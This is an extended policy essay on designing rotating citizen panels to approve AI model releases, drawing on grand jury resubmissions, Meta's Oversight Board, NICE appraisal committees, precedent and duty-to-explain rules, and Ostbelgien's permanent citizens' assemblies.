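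A grand jury needs 12 votes to approve a charge regardless of how many members attend, so attendance affects the result. If 55% of eligible citizens would approve a certain charge and jurors vote independently, a grand jury with 23 members present approves it 69% of the time, but one with 16 approves it only 9% of the time. But a prosecutor who sends an opponent home still needs 12 votes, whereas under a rule requiring a majority of those present, removing an opponent could change the outcome. A release panel could likewise require 13 votes from its 25 seats, with substitutes ready so that absences do not count as refusals.

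The prosecutor controls almost everything the members hear. No judge or defence lawyer is present. According to Lawfare, the grand jury may rely on hearsay, and the suspect cannot cross-examine witnesses. Prosecutors need not present evidence that undermines their case, according to the ABA Journal. They also explain the law to the members. A release panel would be in the same position if the developer chose the evidence, questioned the witnesses and told the panel what standard to apply.

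### Why refusals used to be so rare

Grand juries have historically approved nearly every indictment prosecutors sought. In 2016, the last year for which the Justice Department published figures, they refused six times in more than 150,000 criminal matters, or about 0.004%. In *The Citizens' Revolt*, Reich gives 11 refusals in 162,000 federal cases for 2010. Some of those cases never needed a grand jury, so the refusal rate per vote was probably somewhat higher.

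On the 2016 figures, two grand juries hearing the same case would disagree less than once in 10,000 times. This consistency does not show that the members judged well, because prosecutors had already dropped many weaker cases. Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's analysis, reports that federal prosecutors declined between 22% and 26% of the matters referred to them from 2020 to 2023. Similarly, if release panels approved nearly every system, observers could not interpret the approval rate without knowing which systems developers had held back.

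Grand jury refusals to indict became more common in 2025. Just Security counted at least 18 publicly known refusals by 20 July 2026, many of them in cases against protesters or opponents of President Trump. In February 2026, for example, a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling military personnel they could refuse illegal orders. According to Sellers (2026) in *DOJ Fail (Again)*, a Justice Department lawyer acknowledged in court on 27 October that a grand jury had refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide accused of lying to Congress. Three days later another grand jury refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

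The law firm attributes the refusals to weaker internal screening at the Justice Department, which meant grand juries received cases that prosecutors would once have dropped. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, blamed a "politicized jury" when a grand jury refused to indict a woman accused of threatening to kill the president, CBS News reports. Grand juries in Virginia, Illinois and California also refused to indict, so political feeling among Washington's residents is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Political feeling could still have influenced the juries in those states.

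The change was justified if weaker cases caused the refusals, but closer to drift if the members had become more hostile to the government. Grand juries give no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which it was, and a later grand jury that wanted to respect a refusal would not know the reason for it.

### When prosecutors try again

After a grand jury refuses to indict, prosecutors may present the case again to the same grand jury or to another. The US attorney in Los Angeles told staff to take failed cases to new grand juries, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Just Security cites. Four other cases show how repeat presentations can turn out.

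| Case | Grand jury decisions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Reid, Washington | Three refusals in August 2025 | Prosecutors filed a lesser charge, and a trial jury acquitted her |
| Letitia James, Virginia | Indictment on 9 October 2025; refusals on 4 and 11 December | Prosecutors appealed against a judge's dismissal of the first indictment |
| "Broadview Six", Chicago | Refusal on 9 October 2025; no vote on 16 October; indictment on 23 October | Prosecutors dropped all charges by May 2026 |
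| Kevontae Stewart, Washington | Refusal by a federal grand jury in 2025; indictment by a local one | The chief federal judge allowed the use of local grand juries |

The case against James, New York's attorney general, comes closest to testing the same case on several juries. After a judge dismissed the first indictment because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, a grand jury in Norfolk refused the same charges, and so did another in Alexandria, according to The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents*. Of the three grand juries, one approved the charges and two refused them. The difference may not be due to chance, since by the second hearing the case had attracted wide publicity and a judge had dismissed it.

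Transcripts of the Broadview hearings, which a judge took the rare step of releasing, show how an applicant can influence a panel between votes. The case concerned six people who had protested outside an immigration detention centre. The lead prosecutor told the grand jury she had waited to bring them the case because "I know you and I trust you". The grand jury refused to indict. She returned a week later and said she had not explained the law well enough. One member asked whether prosecutors had "unlimited tries". Another asked whether there were any new facts or "just a different viewpoint", according to CBS News' *Newly released "Broadview Six" grand jury transcript shows prosecutors vouched for case*. When the second member admitted to not having an open mind, the prosecutor sent that member home. The prosecutor's office ended the session without a vote, and a week later the grand jury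 approved the charges.

The members had served long enough for the prosecutor to build a relationship with them, which is one of the dangers short terms are meant to reduce. The transcripts also made it possible to correct the result. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges after Judge April Perry read the full record, and more than 1,000 other grand jury presentations in the district are reportedly under review.

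Stewart's case shows that a limit on resubmission has to cover every body that can grant the same permission. When a federal grand jury refused to indict him on a gun charge, prosecutors went to a local court's grand jury, which indicted him. A developer refused by one country's panel could similarly apply in another country and then offer the system online.

These four cases became known because they were unusual, so they do not show how often a second presentation succeeds.

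### How the odds build up

The table applies the resubmission formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, to 25-member panels that decide by majority and don't know about earlier refusals. Here *q* is one panel's chance of approving the system and *k* is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | 45% of the informed public in favour | 55% in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 91% |
| 3 | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | over 99% |

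A second attempt raises the chance of approval by 21 percentage points in both columns. It adds *q*(1 − *q*), which is the same whether a panel approves 31% or 69% of the time, so it helps a system that most people would reject as much as one that most would accept. The third attempt adds *q*(1 − *q*)², which is 15 points for the unpopular system but only 6.5 for the popular one, because most popular systems have already passed by then. Allowing only one retry would correct many mistaken refusals, but it would still let through about half of the systems that 45% of the public supports.

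Developers do not know *q* in advance, and a refusal suggests that it is lower than they thought. Suppose a developer thinks that 45% and 55% support are equally likely. Its chance of approval is 50% before the first hearing and 42% after one refusal, so it would still want to try again unless the hearing were expensive or slow. If the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had each chosen papers at random, 40% of the papers would have been accepted at least once. The actual figure was 34.2%, because the committees tended to accept the same papers. Resubmission still helps when panels agree about which cases are strong, but it helps less.

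Repeated attempts are also more dangerous for AI releases than for criminal charges, because an approved AI system may go straight to the public. An indictment leads only to a trial, where prosecutors must convince a unanimous jury beyond reasonable doubt. That second check protected Reid after prosecutors failed three times to indict her and charged her with a lesser offence instead.

Athens used a penalty to discourage weak prosecutions. Anyone could bring a public case, but a prosecutor who won less than one-fifth of the votes could be punished, according to *Athenian courts* (2009), a summary of Lanni's book. A similar rule for AI releases would deter only hopeless resubmissions. On a panel of 25, a system with 10% support would get fewer than five votes 90% of the time, but one with 45% support would do so only 0.2% of the time. The rule would save panels time, but it wouldn't stop developers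 from retrying close cases, which are the most likely to succeed by chance.

The federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to notify judges every time a grand jury refuses to indict, and the watchdog group CREW proposed a similar national rule in September 2026. Notifying a judge may expose repeated attempts to indict, but it does not tell the next grand jury why the earlier one refused.

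A stronger rule, based on the Chicago member's question, would admit a resubmission only if it contains new facts, such as a repaired safeguard, and not just a better presentation of the old evidence. The rule would also block a second hearing for a system that the first panel had refused by bad luck, so it might need an exception for very close votes. Somebody independent of the developer would have to compare the new file with the old one, which requires a complete record of what the first panel heard.

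## Panels that publish reasons and keep a record of decisions

Several institutions already divide similar cases among different panels or officials, publish their reasons, keep records of their decisions, and expect later decision-makers to take account of them. None of these institutions selects its members by lottery from the public. Most of their decision-makers are specialists or officials who serve for years, so they have far more time to learn past decisions than a newly drawn citizen panel would.

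### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) allows for 11 to 40 members, who serve up to three terms of three years each. Their terms are staggered, so the whole membership does not change at once.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee of members chooses the cases, and staff assign each standard case to a panel of five. Staff pick the panellists at random as far as members' availability and eligibility allow, but at least one must come from the region that the post under review mainly affects. The panellists look for consensus and take a majority vote if they cannot reach it, and nobody may abstain. They then write a decision that gives their reasons and any dissenting views, and the Board adds it to a public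 database.

Under the charter, earlier decisions have "precedential value", and panels should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. This rule is slightly weaker than presumptive precedent, because a panel must explain its decision but is not expressly required to explain why it departed from an earlier one.

The full Board provides another check, because every member sees a panel's draft before publication and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Suppose that 12 members of a 21-member board would remove a certain post and nine would leave it up. A random panel of five would remove it about 65% of the time, so two panels would disagree about 46% of the time. If the 12 always sent the case to a new panel when the first voted to leave the post up, and then accepted the second panel's decision, the rate of disagreement would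 fall to about 22%. The real effect is probably smaller, since members may let a decision stand even if they would have voted differently.

A citizen panel has no larger body to review its drafts. Organisers could create one by drawing several hundred people and choosing each panel from them. But most of the people reviewing a draft would not have heard the evidence, and they would lack the expertise that Oversight Board members have.

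No study appears to have measured whether the Board's later panels follow earlier ones. *A Love Triangle?* (Tiedeke and Fertmann, 2023) addresses a different question, how the Board, Meta and international human rights institutions interact. The best available evidence comes from *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), by Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek. Douek found that the Board began listing its own past decisions as "sources of authority" in June 2022. In most of the recent cases she read, the Board justified its main legal test by pointing out that it had used the same test in every earlier decision. The test comes from human rights law and asks whether a restriction on speech is clear, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

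This shows that panels apply the same method, but panels using the same test can still reach opposite results. Douek argues that the Board's reasons are too thin to make its decisions predictable. In one case, Meta had put a warning screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in a street. The Board ruled the screen unnecessary because the photograph showed no "clear visual indicators of violence", but it cited no authority for that standard and did not justify it. A later panel judging a photograph of a partly hidden wound would know the earlier outcome but have little help deciding whether its own case was different. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours fewer limits on speech, also complains that the Board's decisions are inconsistent.

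Because staff assign cases partly at random, researchers could compare how different groups of members decide if they knew which members sat on each case. The Board keeps panellists' names secret to protect their safety and independence, so outsiders can't make this comparison. A release system could give researchers coded records that show which members sat together without identifying them.

The Board also has little control over whether its decisions apply to other posts. Meta must carry out the decision on the post in question, but under the charter it has to extend that decision only to "identical content with parallel context", and only if Meta itself decides that doing so is "technically and operationally feasible". Wong and Floridi (2022), in *Meta's Oversight Board*, warn that Meta could avoid almost any precedent by pointing to trivial differences. A similar rule for AI releases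 would let a developer decide whether an earlier refusal covers its next model.

### Four committees with one manual

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether England's National Health Service should pay for new medicines. According to NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2018), the health service must normally fund a treatment within three months of NICE recommending it. NICE can also recommend a medicine for only some of the patients it might treat. It calls this an "optimised" recommendation, which resembles approving an AI release with conditions.

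Four standing committees share the work and follow the same manual, which sets out what evidence companies should submit and how committees should compare a medicine's benefits with its costs. Committees measure benefits mainly in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long patients live with how well they live, so a committee can compare a cancer drug with an asthma drug on one scale. When NICE (2022) consulted on changes to its methods, it listed greater consistency in its recommendations among the changes' main benefits.

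Each NICE committee includes lay members, who contribute the views of patients and carers, alongside doctors, economists and statisticians. NICE publishes the reasons for each recommendation, along with minutes that name the attendees. Companies and patient groups that took part can appeal to a separate panel if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. A successful appeal sends the case back to the committee. Appeals can correct an unfair procedure or an unreasonable recommendation, but they do less to reduce differences between committees, because two opposite recommendations can both be reasonable.

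*The Alphabet Lottery?*, a conference paper, measured those differences by comparing the outcomes of single-medicine appraisals across the four committees, A to D.

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended in full, cancer medicines | 60% | 83% | 50% | 38% |
| Recommended in full, other medicines | 73% | 53% | 55% | 40% |
| Optimised, all medicines | 16% | 21% | 33% | 36% |
| Recommended in full or optimised, all medicines | 85% | 85% | 86% | 76% |

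Committee D gave fewer full recommendations and more optimised ones, and both differences were statistically significant. When the researchers combined the two categories, the remaining gap could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). An earlier version of the study, *Damned If You 'D'?* (2017), found the same pattern. The committees seem to have agreed more about whether patients should get a medicine at all than about how many should get it. Release panels might likewise agree on approval but differ widely over conditions, and a developer might care as much about the conditions as about the approval.

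These averages do not show how often two committees would disagree about the same medicine. The committees judged different medicines, and D may have received harder cases. Even if the cases were equally hard, A and D could disagree about whether to recommend a medicine in any form on as few as 9% of medicines or as many as 39%, depending on how many of the same medicines both would refuse. Measuring the actual rate would require two committees to judge the same cases independently, as at NeurIPS.

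Differences may also come from the people who prepare the evidence. NICE commissions academic groups to check each company's submission. *Review of Possible Causes of Variation* found that the share of appraisals ending in a full recommendation ranged from 43.8% to 66.7% across these groups, although some had handled few cases. The researchers considered the variability low, since most appraisals ended in a full or optimised recommendation. Again, the groups did not examine the same medicines, so the figures cannot separate the groups' influence from the merits of each case. The figures are still a reason to rotate technical reviewers between panels and record who reviewed each file.

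A shared manual also leaves room for judgment. *Normative grounds for NICE decision-making*, a review of empirical research, notes that the literature had no comprehensive summary of the factors committees use in practice. A manual for release panels could standardise the tests and the rating scale, but outsiders would still need the panels' reasons to learn how members weighed the results.

### Choosing which decisions become precedents

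US government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases on matters such as benefits, immigration and patents. Some agencies treat every decision by their appeals bodies as a precedent, while others select only some. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, offers advice on this choice in *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022).

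In this system, officials who decide later cases must follow a precedential decision unless they can distinguish it or the agency has overruled it. ACUS recommends that agencies set criteria for choosing precedents and procedures for designating and overruling them, communicate them to staff and the public, and write all of this into their rules. In an October 2022 draft, ACUS left out brief rulings without an opinion and asked agencies to consider whether their decisions would be useful in future cases and were written in a suitable form.

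Designating particular decisions as precedents separates the question of whether a decision was right for the system in question from whether it should guide later panels. A plain register does not make this distinction. If a panel refuses a model by 13 votes to 12 because of a test result that will soon be out of date, the refusal can stand without becoming a precedent. If the next panel decides by 20 votes to 5 that limiting access to vetted users does not make up for serious help with weapons, that judgment may be worth preserving as a precedent.

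The choice of precedents can also create drift. If the people who designate them prefer caution, they can pick mainly refusals, and later panels will read a stricter set of decisions than their predecessors made. The founding rules could limit this by setting criteria, such as requiring that a precedent answer a new question and have the support of at least 18 of 25 members. Citizen panels, unlike an agency, would have no higher authority to overrule a bad precedent, so a designated decision should carry only presumptive force.

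### Explaining a departure

American and English courts let officials depart from earlier decisions if they acknowledge and explain the change. The American rule comes from a dispute about swearing on live television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated expletives. It then changed its policy and found two music award shows on the Fox network indecent, though it imposed no penalty. An appeals court held that the FCC had not justified the change well enough.

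In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that an agency's change of policy does not automatically call for stricter review than a new policy does. The agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position. It may also have to address its own earlier findings of fact, or the interests of people who relied on the old policy. Faegre Drinker (2009), a law firm, explains that an agency cannot simply disregard rules still in force and must have good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to prove that those reasons are better than the old ones.

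The English rule comes from *North Wiltshire DC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992), a Court of Appeal case about permission to build a house. In 1982 a planning inspector, an official who decides appeals about building permission, refused permission for a house and garage because the site lay outside village limits. When a second application followed in 1989, the local council pointed to the earlier refusal, but a different inspector granted permission without mentioning it. The court quashed the second inspector's decision.

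They did not rule that the second inspector had to refuse. Estates Gazette's *An earlier planning appeal decision that is indistinguishable* explains that a later decision-maker must exercise independent judgment and may disagree with an earlier one, but must first consider the importance of consistency and then give reasons for the departure. This duty arises when the new decision would contradict a critical part of an earlier one in a case that cannot be distinguished. Estates Gazette's *Departure from a conclusion reached in an earlier planning appeal* adds that the duty applies to different sites as well as to the same one.

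Two later cases show how judges enforce the duty. In *Fox Strategic Land and Property Ltd v Secretary of State* (reported in Estates Gazette), a minister deciding two very similar appeals found that one development would not conflict with planning objectives for the area and that the other could. He did not explain the difference, so the court quashed the second decision. In *Gladman Developments Ltd v SSHCLG* (High Court, 2019), earlier inspectors had disagreed about how to read a local policy. The judge held that an inspector must address past decisions even when they conflict, and sent the case back because the inspector had not explained why he departed from the decisions that went the other way.

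The duty might work like this for a release panel. Suppose the September panel refused Mythos 5.1 because help with weapons outweighed the benefit of limiting access, and the developer resubmits the model unchanged in November. Members who want to approve it must first look for a relevant difference. If they find none, they must accept that approval would contradict a critical part of the refusal. They could then explain why they think the September panel gave too little weight to medical research. Writing only that they had "considered all the evidence" would not be enough, because readers could not tell whether they had noticed the refusal.

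Under either country's rule, a panel may depart from a precedent because it weighs the same facts differently, so the duty to explain would not by itself stop applicants from resubmitting repeatedly. In England, a separate rule in the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets a council decline to consider an application similar to one that failed on appeal in the previous two years if nothing significant has changed. A release system would probably need both rules, because the duty to explain applies only once a panel has agreed to hear the case again.

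The American concern for people who relied on the old policy could favour release. A developer that designs its next model to meet the standard of an earlier approval has clearly relied on that approval, while few members of the public could show that they had relied on a refusal in a similar way. A panel that tightens the standard may therefore have to give a fuller explanation than one that relaxes it. The founding rules could correct this by requiring an equally full explanation whenever a panel contradicts an earlier finding about danger.

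Someone must also be able to challenge an unexplained approval. In the North Wiltshire dispute, the council opposed the new permission, so it had a reason to go to court. An AI developer would readily challenge an unexplained refusal but would have no reason to challenge an approval. Unless a regulator or public interest group had the right to challenge approvals, judges would correct only mistaken refusals.

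These cases establish what officials must do, but not whether the duty makes decisions more consistent. The experiments on Chinese judges suggest that an official could also reach a conclusion on other grounds and then write an acceptable explanation. The duty's most dependable benefit is making disagreement visible.

### A test of central checking

Courts review only the decisions that somebody challenges. Permanent staff could instead check drafts before publication, and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals provides an unusually good test of this. The board's judges decide veterans' appeals about disability payments and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, a computer randomly selected 5–10% of their draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

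*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Drafts were selected for review at random, so the two groups should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often those courts overturned a decision. The study included tens of thousands of reviewed cases, enough to detect even a fairly small improvement.

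Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the programme's other purpose, which was to measure accuracy. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the board's score, so looking harder for errors would have made the board look worse. The board reported 94% accuracy, but the researchers rejected that figure, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). One of them, David Ames, who had run the review office, called the figure "essentially arbitrary" and said that producing it wasted some of the board's most talented lawyers. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus add that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve.

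The study could not test whether the possibility of review made all the judges more careful. Every judge knew that any draft might be reviewed, so such an effect would have improved reviewed and unreviewed drafts equally, and comparing the two groups would miss it. The study also concerns legal errors by professional judges, so it provides little evidence about whether staff could help citizens apply a precedent.

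Its lesson about incentives applies more easily. A secretariat that both checked panels' drafts and published a consistency score would have a reason to overlook unexplained departures. A later review by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the veterans' board still checked a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. Release panels could make better use of random selection by sending perhaps one file in ten to a second citizen panel that does not know the first one's decision. Outside researchers could then calculate how often the two panels disagreed, without relying on staff to grade them.

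### What reasons and registers cost

Writing and checking reasons takes time. The Oversight Board aims to decide a standard case within 90 days of announcing it, after a selection stage that can last another 90. Anthropic released version 5.2 of its models 69 days after version 5.1. Even without the selection stage, a panel on the Board's timetable would have published its reasons on 5.1 three weeks after 5.2 was ready.

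The Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, but only by skipping the vote of the full membership, its main safeguard against an unusual panel. It also keeps its workload small by refusing nearly every request. Wong and Floridi report that it issued 20 decisions in 2021, when users submitted over a million cases. A release panel could not be so selective if the law required its approval for every system. The veterans' board, by contrast, handled about 85,000 cases in a single year. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes how three US agencies struggled for years with this trade-off between quantity and quality.

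Release panels could save time by writing shorter reasons for less novel cases. NICE already varies its effort in a similar way, since about a quarter of the appraisals in the study of its academic groups needed only one committee meeting, while others took up to four. For a minor upgrade, a panel might confirm in a page that the earlier findings still apply and explain only what has changed. The panel would first need an independent comparison of the two versions, because a developer has an interest in describing every upgrade as minor.

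Another drawback of agreed texts is that members trying to reach consensus can leave out the disagreements that later panels most need to know about. The Oversight Board's rules allow a decision to include dissenting views, but Douek found no separate dissents and usually only a sentence or two about any disagreement. Members must also keep their deliberations confidential and speak only through joint statements. Some disagreements still become public. Kayyali (2025), in *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, criticises a decision in which a majority let two videos about transgender people stay online. Kayyali, a former member of the Board's staff, thinks the majority failed to take incitement to violence seriously.

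A citizen panel could let a small group of dissenters write their own page without the majority's approval. This would make the record less tidy and might embarrass a panel that wanted to appear united, but later panels could read the objections in full.

Reasons are harder to publish when they depend on secret evidence. NICE often cannot publish its exact cost estimates, because companies give the health service confidential discounts. Readers can see the conclusion and most of the argument, but not the number that may have decided a close case. With an AI release, the secret evidence might be a method for defeating a safeguard. If a panel published only that "testers defeated the safeguard", a later panel could not tell from that record whether an upgrade had fixed the weakness.

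Later panels could read the full evidence in a secure room, but rotation makes secrets harder to keep. If a new panel of 25 sat every three months, 500 people would have had access within five years. Security checks would reduce the risk but would also exclude some people drawn by the lottery. Alternatively, independent testers could examine the confidential file and tell the panel whether the old attack still works. This would protect the secret, but the panel would have to rely on the testers' report.

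The Oversight Board's members read their cases through a tool that Meta builds and maintains, on devices that must meet Meta's security requirements. Release panels should not store their evidence on a developer's system, because the company under review could see what members read or cut off their access.

Finally, a register becomes harder to use as it grows. At 20 decisions a year, as many as the Oversight Board issued in 2021, it would hold 100 after five years. A member who needed half an hour to read each one would take 50 hours to read them all, longer than a five-day hearing. If panels designated only three decisions a year as precedents, members could read all 15 in about a day. They would still need help finding relevant facts in the other 85, and a search tool or staff summary could easily miss a case that supported the opposite decision.

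Letting the developer and its critics each name up to three past decisions would reduce that dependence. Each side has a reason to find cases the other would prefer to leave out, and members could read six decisions in three hours. This would work less well if nobody with enough time and money opposed the release, so the panel might also need an independent advocate to search the register for the strongest precedents against approval.

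## Standing citizens' assemblies with overlapping terms

Some governments have made citizens' assemblies permanent, with rotating members. These assemblies recruit ordinary residents by lottery, so their membership is closer to a release panel's than NICE's or the Oversight Board's is. However, they mostly give advice, usually on a different topic each time.

The best-documented example is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament with powers over education, health care and employment. In February 2019 that parliament voted unanimously to create a Permanent Citizens' Dialogue. Niessen and Reuchamps, who both helped design its rules, explain them in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens’ Assembly* (2019).

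### How the Ostbelgien model works

The Dialogue consists of temporary Citizens' Assemblies, a standing Citizens' Council and a permanent secretariat.

Each Citizens' Assembly has 25 to 50 residents aged 16 or over and considers one topic. Organisers balance the draw by age, sex, place of residence and social background. Members aim for consensus on their recommendations. If they cannot reach it, a four-fifths majority is enough, as long as four-fifths of the members are present. Anyone who votes against can attach a written statement, which is the kind of separate dissent that Douek could not find in the Oversight Board's decisions. The Belgian constitution reserves lawmaking for elected institutions, so the recommendations do not bind parliament, but parliament must publicly justify any rejection. A year after responding, parliament reports to the members on what it has done.

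The Citizens' Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served on an assembly and are willing to continue. It chooses the topics, appoints facilitators and experts, supervises the secretariat, and follows what politicians do with the recommendations. If it cannot agree, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present, and failing that, it postpones the decision to the next meeting. More than half of the members must attend an ordinary meeting, and two-thirds must attend to settle a topic. The Council elects a president every six months, alternating between a woman and a man.

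The secretariat is part of parliament's administration. Its head, the Permanent Secretary, advises the Council at its meetings, prepares and carries out its decisions, runs the lotteries and manages the budget, which was €90,000 in 2019.

Only the Council has overlapping terms. Each assembly is chosen by a new lottery, so the people who write one set of recommendations usually had no part in writing the previous set. If a process for approving AI releases copied this design, a new panel would judge each AI system, while a council of former panel members would choose the experts and check whether developers met their conditions. The earlier calculation that sharing two-thirds of members lowers disagreement from 50% to 27% would apply to the council but not to the panels that made the decisions.

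The politicians who set up the Dialogue hoped for better decisions, a stronger regional identity, and a chance to show that elected leaders listen. Consistency was not their main concern. Macq and Jacquet (2023) report these hopes in *Institutionalising participatory and deliberative procedures*, based on interviews with the leaders of all six parliamentary groups and others involved.

### When Council members leave

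Published accounts disagree about when the Council replaces its members. Under the original decree, members serve 18-month terms, and new members replace eight of the 24 every six months. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*, gives the same rule. But the decree made an exception for the first Council, in which eight members were to leave after each of the first three assemblies, so the six-month rule could have taken effect only after the third.

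Parliament replaced this rule by amending the decree five years after passing it, at a sitting that also discussed the fourth assembly's recommendations. Pesch, reporting for the Belgian broadcaster BRF, says the amendment brought Council terms into line with the assemblies. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, likewise describe a third of the Council changing after each assembly. Council turnover is therefore now tied to the assemblies rather than to fixed dates. According to *When sortition becomes an institution*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizen participation, the eight longest-serving members leave.

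The change probably slows rotation. Parliament now plans five assemblies per legislature, or about one a year, so a member who stays for three of them would serve for about three years instead of 18 months. That would give members more time to learn the work, but an unusual draw would also affect the Council for twice as long, and only eight new people would join each year instead of the 16 under the old rule.

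### What the Council leaves to its staff

Junius's article is about *capture*, in which powerful groups deliberately steer public policy at the public's expense. Between March and May 2023, Junius interviewed ten assembly members, four Council members, two of the model's designers and one employee of parliament's administration. Junius chose these 17 people because they were available (a convenience sample), so their views may not be typical. Junius asked where the system was vulnerable and does not claim that anyone had captured it.

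The Council formally selects the experts, but in practice the secretariat drew up a list and the Council had always adopted it. One Council member told Junius that it would be very difficult to find out if the secretary manipulated the selection. The administration employee found it uncomfortable to realise "how much subtle power we hold".

Members gave two main reasons for relying on staff. The Council met only once a month, for a small attendance fee (€64 in 2019 for a meeting of under four hours), and its members did not want to do most of the work themselves. They were also new to the role. One called the setting overwhelming and said that making important decisions in it did not come naturally. Members were not complaining about their reliance on staff, and one praised the secretariat for always asking for members' opinions.

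Even a fair-minded official narrows what an assembly hears by choosing who speaks to it. The Council may still have accepted every list because they were all good. The secretariat often struggled to find suitable experts, and mostly used Germans with no stake in Ostbelgien's affairs.

The Council also made the secretariat responsible for monitoring what happened to recommendations. One member called this a full-time job and said that the Council had neither the means nor the energy for it. The officials who carried out the recommendations had to make many choices themselves, partly because the assemblies had not always made clear what they meant. A release panel could cause the same problem with a condition such as "access for trusted researchers only". By the time a developer asked who counts as trusted, the panel would have dissolved, and staff would have to decide unless the panel's written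 reasons answered the question.

### How the bodies check one another

Junius also found evidence that the system can correct itself. Assembly members and academic observers complained that one facilitator was steering the discussion too much. The secretariat called a meeting to hear all sides, and the organisers replaced him. Both the Council and parliament oversee the secretariat. The Council can also exclude an assembly member who has a serious conflict of interest, although it had never done so. The member can appeal to parliament's leadership. Junius concludes that dividing power among several bodies makes capture harder.

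The facilitator's case shows that citizens can recognise and stop heavy-handed behaviour when it happens in front of them. A slanted list of experts would be harder to notice, because members never meet the people left off it. A release panel's critics could have the right to nominate some of the experts, or the secretariat could publish the names it considered and rejected.

Outsiders provided little further scrutiny. Even the regional media rarely covered the assemblies' discussions or recommendations. Most of the participants Junius interviewed had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt. Decisions on well-known AI systems would attract far more attention, though the choice of experts might not.

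The Council may have become more assertive since those interviews. Velghe and colleagues reported in January 2025 that it regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and the heads of parliamentary committees. Its representatives also attend committee meetings to make sure politicians understand what an assembly meant. The original decree required only that the Council be informed of progress. This does not necessarily contradict Junius, since the secretariat could track every recommendation while a few Council members pursued the ones they cared about. The account comes partly from people who designed the system, since Niessen and Reuchamps are among its six authors.

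### Experienced members and newcomers

One risk of overlapping terms is that experienced members will dominate newcomers. The Ostbelgien Council's voting rule gives newcomers limited protection. When all 24 members attend, a two-thirds majority is 16 votes, which is exactly the number of members who stay on after a replacement. If those 16 agree, they can outvote all eight newcomers, but the newcomers can block a decision if one of the 16 joins them. The newcomers and the middle group can also together outvote the eight longest-serving members.

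Attendance could matter more than seniority. An ordinary meeting can go ahead with 13 members, and nine votes are then enough for a decision. A small group of regular attenders could therefore decide for the whole Council, although its practice of seeking consensus makes this less likely.

These rules show who could win a vote, but not who influences the discussion. Junius did not compare members by length of service. In the interviews, members who felt unsure of themselves said they turned to the secretariat. One said that because the staff have expertise and have organised several assemblies, the Council often follows them. The staff may therefore have the influence over newcomers that one would expect of senior members.

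Some members are also more active than others for reasons unrelated to length of service. Junius found that the delegations that present an assembly's recommendations to parliament after it ends were made up mostly of older, highly educated men, and one assembly member said it was "usually the same few people". The Council also recruits from volunteers. When organisers set up the first Council, they reserved six seats for people who had served on a 20-member citizens' panel in 2017, and ten of the 20 were available. Overlapping terms would give the most willing people more time in office, and they may differ from the public in ways that a quota on age or sex does not correct.

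A release system could test whether returning members dominate newcomers by recording each member's private vote before and after discussion. If newcomers regularly moved towards the returning members' view and the reverse was rare, seniority would be a likely explanation. The returning members might still be right, because they have seen similar evidence before, so the test would work best on cases where specialists agree that both answers are reasonable.

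Shorter terms would reduce this risk but might increase outside influence. Junius cites a 2011 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that shorter term limits in the lower chambers of US state legislatures shifted power from legislators to organised interest groups.

### Full replacement in Paris and Aachen

Paris and the German city of Aachen also have permanent assemblies, but they replace all the members at once.

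| Body | Members | Length of service | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien, Citizens' Council | 24 | three assemblies, or about three years at the planned pace | eight at a time |
| Ostbelgien, Citizens' Assembly | 25–50 | one topic | all at once |
| Paris | 100 | about a year, after a first term of 16 months | all at once |
| Aachen | 56 in 2025 | one annual round | all at once |

Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, an article written with the help of AI, describes the first three groups to serve on the city's citizens' assembly. The first served from November 2021 to March 2023, the second from July 2023 to July 2024, and the third for about a year from September 2024. Their terms did not overlap, with a gap of about four months between the first and second groups and about two months between the second and third.

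In Paris, city officials help members turn their recommendations into formal proposals for the city council, and the full assembly approves the text before it goes forward. The officials provide some continuity because they can use what they learned from earlier proposals, but they also influence the wording. The second assembly used this process to write a draft resolution on homelessness after about 30 hearings.

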